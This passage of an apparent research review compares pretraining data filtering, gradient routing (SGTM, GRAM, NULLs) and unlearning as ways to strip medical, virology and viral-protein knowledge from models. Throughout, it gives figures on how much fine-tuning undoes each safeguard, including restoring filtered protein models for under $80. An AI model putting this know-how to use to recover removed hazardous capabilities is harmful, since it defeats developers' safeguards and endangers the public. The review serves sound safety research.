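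The second version, removal, also replaces each marked token with a placeholder. The model then learns nothing from the word "catheter", but it has less context for the rest of the sentence.

### Labelling millions of tokens

Both versions need a label for every token, and people can't label billions of them. Rathi and Radford took their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics. The procedure had four steps:

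1. They took a ready-made autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 features. One language model described each feature in words, and another decided which descriptions were medical. After they discarded unreliable descriptions, 600 features remained.
2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, four standard deviations above their average.
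3. They extended each mark to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. This step catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", not just the last word.
4. They used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier, because running Gemma over the whole pretraining set would have cost too much.

The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. It therefore uses a linear classifier on top of two 224-million-parameter language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. On web pages it had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, an off-the-shelf model of similar total size.

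Running this classifier over the training text of the 1.8-billion-parameter model takes about 8% as many arithmetic operations as training that model, by a rough count. This percentage falls for larger models if the classifier stays the same size.

### A slowdown of 7,000

At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns were larger than for smaller models.

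The slowdown grows because extra compute improves a filtered model's medical predictions less than it improves an unfiltered model's. Suppose the unfiltered model's loss falls as C^(−a), where C is training compute, and the filtered model's loss falls as C^(−b), with b smaller than a. The compute an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered one then grows as C^(b/a), so the slowdown grows as C^(1 − b/a). If b were half a, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the slowdown ten times larger.

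The slowdown of 7,000 is less certain than the slowdown of 30. Larger models were also trained on proportionally more text, so compute grew with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 means the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, which is within the range tested. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest model in the series, so the estimate seems to depend on extending the trend line beyond the data.

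Loss also overstates how much capability token filtering removes, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge for the masking version. A model that was never trained to predict medical words will give them a low probability, whatever else it has learned about medicine.

Filtering had to start early to work well. In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made loss masking about ten times less effective. Filtering only the last part of the data is therefore a poor way for a developer to save effort.

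### Answers to medical questions

For a fairer test, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to answer questions. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Token filtering lowered scores slightly in biology and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

They also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made answers three to four times less likely to be relevant and coherent. It made correct answers about ten times rarer according to the paper's main text, and up to twenty times rarer according to a figure caption. Document filtering had a milder effect. One question was how adults usually get botulism. The document-filtered model's answer correctly included contaminated food, but much of the rest was wrong. The answer from the model trained with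 loss masking gave bullying and social media as causes, and the answer from the model trained with removal was about cell division.

The harm to biology was clearer when Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison at a billion parameters, with each filter removing a fifth of all tokens. They measured the loss on the correct answers to questions, which is more sensitive than accuracy in small models. Token removal raised this loss by 3.04 in medicine and 1.01 in biology, and document filtering raised it by 1.27 and 0.44. Token removal did more than twice as much damage in both subjects, but both filters raised the loss about three times as much in medicine as in biology. A document filter strict enough to do the same damage to medicine as token removal might still have harmed biology more, but they didn't test one.

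### What fine-tuning restored

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned every model on medical papers until its loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's. For comparison, they tested RMU, which scrambles a trained model's activations on text from the forget set.

As models grew, the attack needed a smaller share of pretraining compute against every safeguard, with the steepest fall for RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many. Before the attack, RMU had looked by far the strongest, with a loss on medical text three times that of token removal, but most of that advantage disappeared within a couple of steps.

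Absolute amounts can move differently. To the token counts for document filtering given earlier, Glarou and Jaggi add figures for RMU and token removal, in millions of tokens:

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
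| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

As models grew, token removal became slightly harder to undo, though the fine-tuning needed to undo it fell from about 0.007% to 0.001% of pretraining. The increase in difficulty at the largest size may come partly from a stricter filter, which removed 20% of tokens at that size and 15% at the others. Document filtering and RMU became slightly easier to undo.

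The advantage of token removal is much smaller here. At a billion parameters, undoing it took about twice as many tokens as undoing document filtering, while the ratios from Rathi and Radford imply about nine times as many at 1.8 billion. The studies differed in optimiser and classifier as well as model size. The RMU results are even less comparable, because here RMU was added to filtering. The numbers from Glarou and Jaggi are also coarse. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so every attack in the table lasted two to six steps.

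Fine-tuning for so few steps can't teach a model much medicine. When the token-filtered model with 521 million parameters first matched the unfiltered one on medical papers, its loss on the answers to medical questions was still 2.34 higher, down from 2.64. On average, it gave each token of a correct answer about a tenth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. This supports the view that such attacks mostly teach vocabulary and style. Both studies therefore probably underestimate how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to get useful answers.

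The advantage of filtering over unlearning has independent support. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on chess games but masked the loss on replies to check. They trained other models on these replies and then removed the skill, in some cases by gradient ascent or a method like RMU. Models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to acquire it than models that had once learned it, even when both started from the same level of performance.

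### Errors in the labels

In biology or cybersecurity, a developer may not be able to train such an accurate classifier. Rathi and Radford simulated worse ones by flipping labels at random. Their classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping each label with probability r raises the error rate to

1 − 0.89 · (1 − r) − 0.11 · r

Flipping 5% of labels, for example, gives an error rate of about 15%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the slowdown fell steeply with the first few percentage points of added error and then levelled off, so a good filter loses much of its effect if it becomes slightly worse.

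A stricter threshold can compensate. The classifier gives each token a probability of being medical, and the developer removes tokens whose probability is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more medical text but also more harmless text. With the document classifier that Glarou and Jaggi used, the threshold with the best F1 score would have left 15% of medical documents in the training data. Removing a fifth of all text caught 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents removed were not medical.

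Rathi and Radford found that strict filtering brought large enough models closer to the desired combination of poor medical and good general performance. A strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of everything else, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. However, strict filtering also reduced performance somewhat in every subject.

Training the token classifier worked nearly as well with labels for whole sentences or documents as with labels for single tokens. When a model with 13 million parameters supplied the labels, a larger token classifier trained on them became more accurate than that model, but a document classifier did not. This matters for developers of the most capable models, who may have no stronger model to do the labelling.

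Flipping labels at random is a mild test, because a real classifier is more likely to miss a whole subtopic, such as one family of viruses described in unusual terms. The model would then learn that subtopic nearly as well as it would without filtering, and the experiments with flipped labels don't measure this. Some other methods still work when some labels are missing, because they confine a capability to particular weights that the developer can later delete.

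### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer would usually prefer a refusal to a confident answer about botulism and bullying. One might expect filtering to make refusal harder to teach, since a model that knows nothing about a subject may not recognise questions about it. Earlier work found something similar with toxic text.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Loss masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

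They suggest that refusal training only requires a filtered model to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is different, because toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words in a hostile context. Consistent with this explanation, simple classifiers trained on the activations of small filtered models could separate medical text from other text, but they were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease than classifiers trained on the activations of an unfiltered model. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it harder to make it refuse only some.

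### Could the trend reverse?

Rathi and Radford worry that the benefit of filtering could shrink again in models much larger than theirs, and they call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a handful of examples that a search tool adds to its prompt. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because a model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason at length about the dangerous task, giving a classifier that monitors the reasoning more evidence. Such monitoring helps only where the developer runs the model.

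*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) raises the concern that a filter would have to become more accurate as models grow to keep the same level of protection. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in training data, and recent experiments found that the number of examples needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant across model sizes. Larger models train on more text, so a filter that misses a fixed percentage of harmful examples lets more of them through.

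The chess experiments help to separate two questions that are easy to confuse: how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered one, and how capable it is in absolute terms. Marosi and Antal found that withholding part of a skill's training signal multiplies the odds of a correct response by approximately

(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

where f is the share of the signal that remains, and τ is how much the rest of the data teaches about the skill, relative to what the skill's own examples teach. As the chess models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to 0.015. If a filter missed 3% of the examples, the odds would start at 16% of the unfiltered model's and fall to 4%. They could never fall below 3%, because τ can't be negative. On this account, missed examples limit how far the gap can widen but don't make it close again.

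The formula held without adjustment for replies to check in chess and for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Other skills required fitted parameters, so extrapolating the formula to virology would be speculative.

Filtered models keep improving in absolute terms as they grow. Marosi and Antal describe filtering as a delay, because a model that has lost part of the training signal reaches a given level of skill later, after more general progress. Models may also be able to infer a good deal of what even a perfect filter removes. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which no check ever occurred, then gave them pairs of positions in which the same two moves swapped legality because of a check. The smallest model, with 9.7 million parameters, preferred the legal move in both positions 65% of the time, and a model with 163 million did so 78% of the time.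 Models trained on all games did so 93% to 97% of the time. The rules of chess are unusually regular, and facts about particular viruses are probably much harder to infer from other text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the general question of whether harmful abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

Models also learn a missing skill more easily as their general ability improves, which explains why undoing a filter took a smaller share of pretraining in larger models. Marosi and Antal filtered out 97% of the text about the programming language Rust while training a 7-billion-parameter model. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model of the same general ability. When they continued training it on unfiltered text, it closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that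 the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Before this extra training, 18% of the Rust programs it wrote compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After extra training equal to 13% of the original run, 37% compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. Rust made up about 0.2% of the extra training text, so an attacker who fine-tuned on Rust alone would probably need far less.

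## Confining a capability to removable parts of the network: SGTM and GRAM

Data filtering has two drawbacks that a better classifier can reduce but not remove. The whole network learns from any hazardous text the filter misses. Everyone also gets the same filtered model, so a developer who wants to offer vetted laboratories a model that knows virology has to pretrain a second one. Gradient routing addresses both problems by keeping the hazardous text in the training data and controlling which weights learn from it. The developer can then delete those weights, or keep them for approved users.

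### Gradient routing and absorption

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the technique as a small change to backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight should move after a batch. Backpropagation starts from the loss L and works backwards. For each number v that the network computed on the way to its prediction, it adds up v's influence on the loss through every later number u that depends directly on v:

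∂L/∂v = sum over u of α(v,u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

In ordinary training, every α is 1. In gradient routing, the developer sets the α values separately for each piece of text. An α of 0 blocks the learning signal at that point, so the text does not update the weights behind it by that route. The prediction stays the same because the whole network still computes it.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model in which the word "California" could teach the middle layers only through a single number in their activations. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the model had learned those words in the usual way. They call this effect absorption and suggest that it happens in three steps:

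1. Labelled text creates features in the chosen weights that are useful for related text too.
2. Those features help to predict related text that nobody has labelled, which reduces the error on it.
3. With less error left to correct, the other weights learn less from that text.

The third step follows from the loss function. At the model's output, the learning signal for a correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. For example, the next word in an unlabelled virology paper might be "capsid". If the general weights alone would give it a probability of 0.1 and the virology weights raise this to 0.9, the signal shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1, and the general weights learn much less from the passage.

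If absorption works, routing requires fewer labels than filtering does. Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added extra neurons, routed selected words from the labelled tree stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. With incomplete labels, this raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did, even after fine-tuning on 64 of those stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted fine-tuning best. Routing also reduced performance on the other stories, and routing more text reduced it further.

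The damage was more obvious in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on WMDP biology papers by 1.69 and on ordinary web text by even more, 1.94. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and attacked it with 20 steps on two of the biology papers. The loss on biology ended 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. Some of the removal was therefore specific to biology, though training on only two papers is a very weak attack.

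Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found similar damage when they routed repeated passages to separate neurons. The rest of the network had come to depend on those neurons, a problem they call co-adaptation, so deleting the neurons made the model worse at predicting new text. Strict routing also slowed general learning, because the shared weights could not learn from the routed passages.

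### SGTM

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (December 2025) addressed co-adaptation in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a variant called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons as forget weights. The rest are retain weights. The training rules depend on how a classifier has labelled the text:

| Training text | Forget weights | Retain weights |
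|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as unwanted | Active and learning | Active but not learning |
| Confidently labelled as wanted | Set to zero | Active and learning |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Active and learning | Active and learning |

After training, the developer permanently sets the forget weights to zero. The rest of the network should not depend on them, because the model trained without them on text labelled as wanted.

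SGTM also differs from the method of Cloud and colleagues in where it blocks learning. It calculates all the gradients normally and then discards those for the retain weights. The masks that Cloud and colleagues used stop gradients at an activation, so they also change what earlier layers learn, and they still let some of the weights they should protect change.

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled and measured how much of it the retain weights learned. When they left 20% unlabelled, that came to 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second amount to the first leakage, and here it was 0.7%. For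 filtering it is 100% by definition, because the whole model learns from everything the filter misses.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, even though the number of forget neurons per layer stayed the same. This trend is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny. SGTM left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did, and it removed Spanish better than filtering only when the labels missed some of the Spanish text.

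Shilov and colleagues looked for direct evidence of absorption by measuring which weights Spanish and English would each change without masks. Relative to their size, the forget weights received much larger updates from Spanish than from English, but the retain weights received only slightly smaller updates from Spanish. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, so absorption is still not fully explained.

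### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They labelled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which gives each article a main topic, so an article labelled as medicine or chemistry may still contain a good deal of biology. These errors are closer to the ones a developer would face than errors made by removing labels at random.

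The comparison included a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives each model's performance as the share of full training compute that an ordinary model would need to do equally well.

| Text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4–5% | 4–5% | 1% |
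| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| General knowledge | 110% | 115% | 95% |

SGTM removed the most biology. It kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but less than the weak filter. The models trained on filtered data both beat the ordinary model on general knowledge because other articles took the place of the removed ones in their training.

Deleting weights can also make a model give very low probabilities to certain words, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. To reduce this effect, Shilov and colleagues fitted each model with a correction that could raise or lower the score of each token in its vocabulary. They also checked that errors had increased across biology text and not just on a few words. They found similar trade-offs when they removed military history and warfare instead of biology.

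They then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of the unfiltered model:

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Undoing SGTM took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, seven times as many as undoing RMU. That is about two thirds of the amount of biology text in the training set, so the attacker had to repeat much of the original training. The absolute figures depend heavily on the attack, however. Glarou and Jaggi undid document filtering in a model of similar size with about 1/700 of the tokens needed to undo the weak filter here.

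SGTM's general knowledge was slightly worse than the filtered models', which might have slowed its relearning. To check, the team repeated the attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were no better than SGTM on general knowledge. SGTM then took about as long to undo as the weak filter. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. On this evidence, SGTM resists fine-tuning about as well as filtering does, and its advantage is that it removes more when the labels are imperfect.

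With the settings used in these tests, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, which matters if a developer wants to give the intact model to approved biologists. It matched only an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, because 64 neurons per layer, learning almost alone, could not absorb the subject efficiently. Looser masking and more forget neurons raised this figure to 70%, but they also raised the figure after deletion from 1% to 12%.

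### GRAM: one module for each subject

Roland and colleagues, mostly from the company AE Studio and working with Anthropic, published gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) in July 2026. They designed it to produce good models both with and without each capability. They call a particular set of capabilities a capability profile. Filtering requires a separate training run for each profile, whereas GRAM trains one model and produces the profiles by switching modules on and off.

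Each MLP block in a GRAM model has a large core and several smaller modules, one for each sensitive subject. The block's output is the sum of the active parts:

output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

Here h is the input to the block, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The label of the training text determines which modules are on, so GRAM doesn't need to learn which module to use.

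For a batch of general text, the core is always active and learns. Sometimes a randomly chosen module is active and learns too. For a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module both help with the prediction, and the module always learns. The core learns from only some of these batches. Three settings control the procedure:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that the core also learns from a batch on a sensitive subject.
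- Core robustness is the probability that a general batch also activates a random module.
- The auxiliary factor sets how often training draws on each sensitive subject, relative to its natural share of the data.

Roland and colleagues measured the effects of the first two settings on a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with four story topics standing in for sensitive subjects. They used the compute ratio, where 1 matches the fully trained baseline. Increasing the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 raised the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. At a spread of 1, fine-tuning raised the ratio on removed topics to 0.97, so the separation between retained and removed topics had almost disappeared.

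Core robustness works best at a middle value. At 0, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module removed but 0.87 with one switched on, because the modules had never trained on general text. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. At 1, removing every module reduced the ratio to 0.79 because the core had come to depend on them, which is the same co-adaptation problem as before.

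In the main experiments, the auxiliary spread was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches, though the module may have absorbed much of what the core would otherwise have learned. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this in its summary of the work, describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model trains on virology.

### Four subjects at 800 million parameters

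Several methods can be compared directly on the story model. The attack fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 stories from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
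| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Removed topics keep high ratios even after filtering because children's stories are so alike that a model can learn most of what it needs for a story about aliens from stories about other things. GRAM closely matched filtering in every column, while the attack undid almost everything MaxEnt had removed.

Roland and colleagues then trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The sensitive subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each GRAM module was a tenth as wide as the core. Four modules added about 200 million parameters in total, though most were switched off at any one time.

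The general text included scientific papers processed the same way as the papers on the sensitive subjects. Without them, a filtered model might have done badly on virology papers simply because it had never been trained on a scientific paper, and an attacker could have quickly improved its performance by teaching it the format. Including these papers may be one reason filtering held up better here than in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments.

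GRAM's results were again close to filtering's on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects, and it resisted fine-tuning about as well. With the virology module on, the model's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Turning the module up from 0 to 1 restored the capability gradually, without affecting general text. Filtering took five training runs to produce the five profiles in this comparison, while GRAM took one run as long as the baseline's. Four modules can produce 16 profiles.

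### The attack that didn't grow with the models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio fell on removed subjects but stayed close to the baseline on general text and virology, which were retained in this test. Their explanation is that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning the language in general, whereas a large model gains more from text on the subject itself.

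Larger models also recovered less after fine-tuning. But the attacker had half a million tokens per subject at every model size, so the attack data fell from about 0.05% of the amount used in pretraining for the smallest model to 0.0005% for the largest. The attacker of the 5-billion-parameter model would have needed about 54 million tokens per subject to have the same share of the subject's training text as at 50 million parameters.

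Anthropic writes that bypassing the protection became "relatively more difficult and expensive" with scale. The experiment supports this only for an attacker whose supply of text is fixed. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend when they measured the attack as a share of pretraining. Half a million tokens is also far less than the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. Filtering also improved with scale under Roland and colleagues' attack, so the trend is not evidence that GRAM is especially resistant.

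The two largest sizes had only one training run each, and GRAM's result for retained virology at 5 billion parameters was unexpectedly high. Roland and colleagues traced the high result to a change in their code. Large batches don't fit in memory, so developers process them in pieces and add up the gradients before updating the weights. In the earlier code, gradients from general text leaked into the modules during this step. Fixing the leak in a 200-million-parameter model raised the compute ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects almost unchanged. Ordinary details of large-scale training can easily interfere with routing.

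### When half the labels are missing

These experiments assumed perfect labels. Roland and colleagues next removed the labels from half the training text and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as general text. For this text, GRAM activated every module and updated all the weights, relying on absorption to direct the virology text to the virology module.

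| Method | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, half the labels | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering, half the labels | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA, half the labels | – | 0.85 |

GRAM therefore removed much more than filtering did, and it reduced general performance only slightly. This is the strongest result in its favour, because a filter's value depends so much on catching nearly everything. To get good performance, however, the team had to change the architecture, shrinking each module from about 10% of the baseline's MLP width to 1.25%, and the core to 95%. The figures also describe the models before any relearning attack, and SGTM's fast initial relearning is a reason to test GRAM against one.

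Neither this test nor Rathi and Radford's test with flipped labels covers a classifier that misses a whole subtopic. Absorption might still work in that case if the missed papers resembled the labelled ones closely enough, as "Oregon" resembled "California". *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies monitors with systematic blind spots, in models of up to 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning. It routes updates into adapters added to a frozen pretrained model, so it concerns behaviour learned after pretraining rather than knowledge learned during it.

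### Is GRAM necessary?

LoRA adapters may make GRAM unnecessary. A developer can pretrain a model on filtered text, freeze it, and then train a small adapter for each sensitive subject. Removing the adapters leaves the filtered model. At 800 million parameters, this method matched GRAM's performance with the same training compute, and its results stayed close to those of filtering up to 5 billion parameters. It requires no change to pretraining beyond the filter.

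Roland and colleagues also tried building GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and replacing the filtered model's adapters with small MLPs. The kind of module had little effect on the results, which depended mainly on the training procedure. The conditions may have favoured LoRA, though, because the adapters trained for only one phase and each subject had little text, and earlier research suggests that adapters learn less well from large amounts of data.

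GRAM did better than the LoRA adapters when several modules were switched on at once. Its performance on virology stayed the same with all four modules active, although the model had never trained in that configuration. With all four LoRA adapters active, performance fell in every subject. A developer who wants to offer many combinations of capabilities would have some reason to prefer GRAM. GRAM also did better in the test with half the labels missing, where the base model under the LoRA adapters had already learned from the unlabelled virology text.

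A developer releasing an open-weight model without any of the sensitive capabilities needs only one profile, so only the second advantage matters to them. If the labels are good, filtering gives the same protection more simply. GRAM is more useful to the developer of a closed model with several kinds of customer, but a thief who copied all the weights would get the modules too, unless the developer stored them separately.

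### Isolating millions of sources

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, and Roland and colleagues tested up to 20 modules on children's stories. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, treated each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles as something a developer might want to remove. Each layer of their models, called NULLs, has shared neurons that are active for all text and a pool of other neurons called sinks. An article's title determines a pseudo-random set of sinks that are active whenever the model trains on that article. In a 1-billion-parameter model, each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of those sinks.

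NULLs don't block any gradients, so the shared neurons learn from every article. But a fact that appears in only one article tends to end up in that article's sinks, because training on other articles keeps disturbing what the shared neurons have learned about the fact and rarely activates the same sinks. Once the sinks can predict the fact, the shared neurons learn little more from it. Training repeatedly reinforces facts that appear in many articles, so they stay in the shared neurons.

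To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. The model then lost facts found only in the removed article but kept facts that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without that article. Average performance on four general tests matched that of a standard model, within the margin of error.

This achieves the privacy aim of unlearning but would do little to remove knowledge of virology, most of which appears in many articles and would remain in the shared neurons. Permanently deleting the sinks of every virology article wouldn't work either, because it would damage the model's knowledge of everything else. Each article uses 1.25% of the pool, so if each article's sinks are selected independently, deleting the sinks of just 200 articles would remove about 92% of the pool.

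Grouping text by topic before training avoids the second problem. Ghosal and colleagues did this for another 1-billion-parameter model, treating the seven Harry Potter books as one source and dividing a collection of web text into 5,000 others. With the Harry Potter sinks turned off, the model relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never trained on them. NPO suppressed the same books in a standard model, but the effect disappeared within 10 fine-tuning steps. But for dangerous knowledge, the developer would have to decide before pretraining which topics might need removing, as with GRAM.

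### From prediction to practical use

The evidence for these methods is mostly how well the models predict text (their loss), apart from NULLs' fill-in questions and general tests. Neither SGTM nor GRAM has results on WMDP questions, and nobody has measured whether a person could get useful help with a dangerous task from a model after deletion. In the medical filtering experiments, loss recovered well before the ability to answer questions did, although loss usually tracks ability fairly well. Some dangerous capabilities may also share too much with ordinary knowledge for any module to separate them.

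Deleting a module doesn't stop a model from using virology information supplied in its prompt, which was also the main weakness of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. A member of the GRAM team replied on the forum LessWrong, on behalf of Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, that removal is still useful because it forces an attacker to supply large amounts of text, which the developer of a closed model can monitor.

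Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant would strengthen GRAM's separation or erode it. If that training included unlabeled virology examples, for instance, the core might learn from them. GRAM has not been used in any production model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be."

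## Filtered protein models: removal undone for about 80 dollars

Some developers of biological models filter the training data as a safeguard before releasing the weights. Examples in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* include Evo 2, a DNA model, and the open-weight version of ESM3, a protein model. In a study published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral proteins to test how well this kind of safeguard withstands fine-tuning. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, but fine-tuning restored the lost ability for less than $80 of computing.

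### What a protein language model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. The study used the design of ESM-2, a family of models from Meta that train by predicting hidden letters from the letters on both sides. To do this well, a model has to learn which amino acids tend to occur together, which depends on how proteins fold and function. Biologists use protein language models to estimate the effects of mutations, or fine-tune them for other tasks. These models can't answer questions or explain a laboratory procedure.

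These models are usually small. Most of the 1,196 biological models that Epoch AI surveyed had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Epoch AI suggests that data limits progress in this field more than computing power does. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* that beyond a certain size, models get worse at predicting how well a protein variant works. The largest protein models have reached 98 billion parameters, but *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* notes that smaller ones cost less to run and fit on more modest hardware.

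AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes specialised biological models as typically open-weight, but the survey found that weights were available for about 23% of them. The code to run the model was available for 58%, and the training data for 46%. Universities build most of these models, and many research groups start from an existing open one, most often ESM-2. Some developers have justified releasing their weights by citing filtering, so it matters whether the filter still works after release.

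### What filtering took away

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, which made up 4.8% of the training sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%. They also trained an unfiltered model of each size. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral data but had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

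The study measured three abilities:

- Filling gaps: predicting a hidden amino acid from the rest of the protein.
- Predicting mutation effects: ranking mutations by how much they change a protein's function or stability. The score is the correlation between the model's ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.
- Predicting contacts: identifying amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds. A simple classifier makes this prediction from the model's internal activity.

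Filtering weakened all three abilities on viral proteins. In the 650-million-parameter model, the broadest filter raised the gap-filling loss by 0.161, so the model gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability on average. The table shows results for the other two abilities after filtering out all viral proteins but not their lookalikes.

| Model size (parameters) | Change in mutation-effect correlation, viral proteins | Change in contact precision, viral proteins |
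|---|---|---|
| 150 million | No significant change | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

The loss grew with size because the unfiltered models gained more from being larger. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and 0.071 with it. For mutations in non-viral proteins, the increases were 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering also hardly changed gap-filling on non-viral proteins, and it slightly improved contact prediction on them in the two largest models. Filtering therefore weakened viral ability while leaving non-viral ability almost unchanged, and this separation improved with scale, as it had in the language models of Rathi and Radford.

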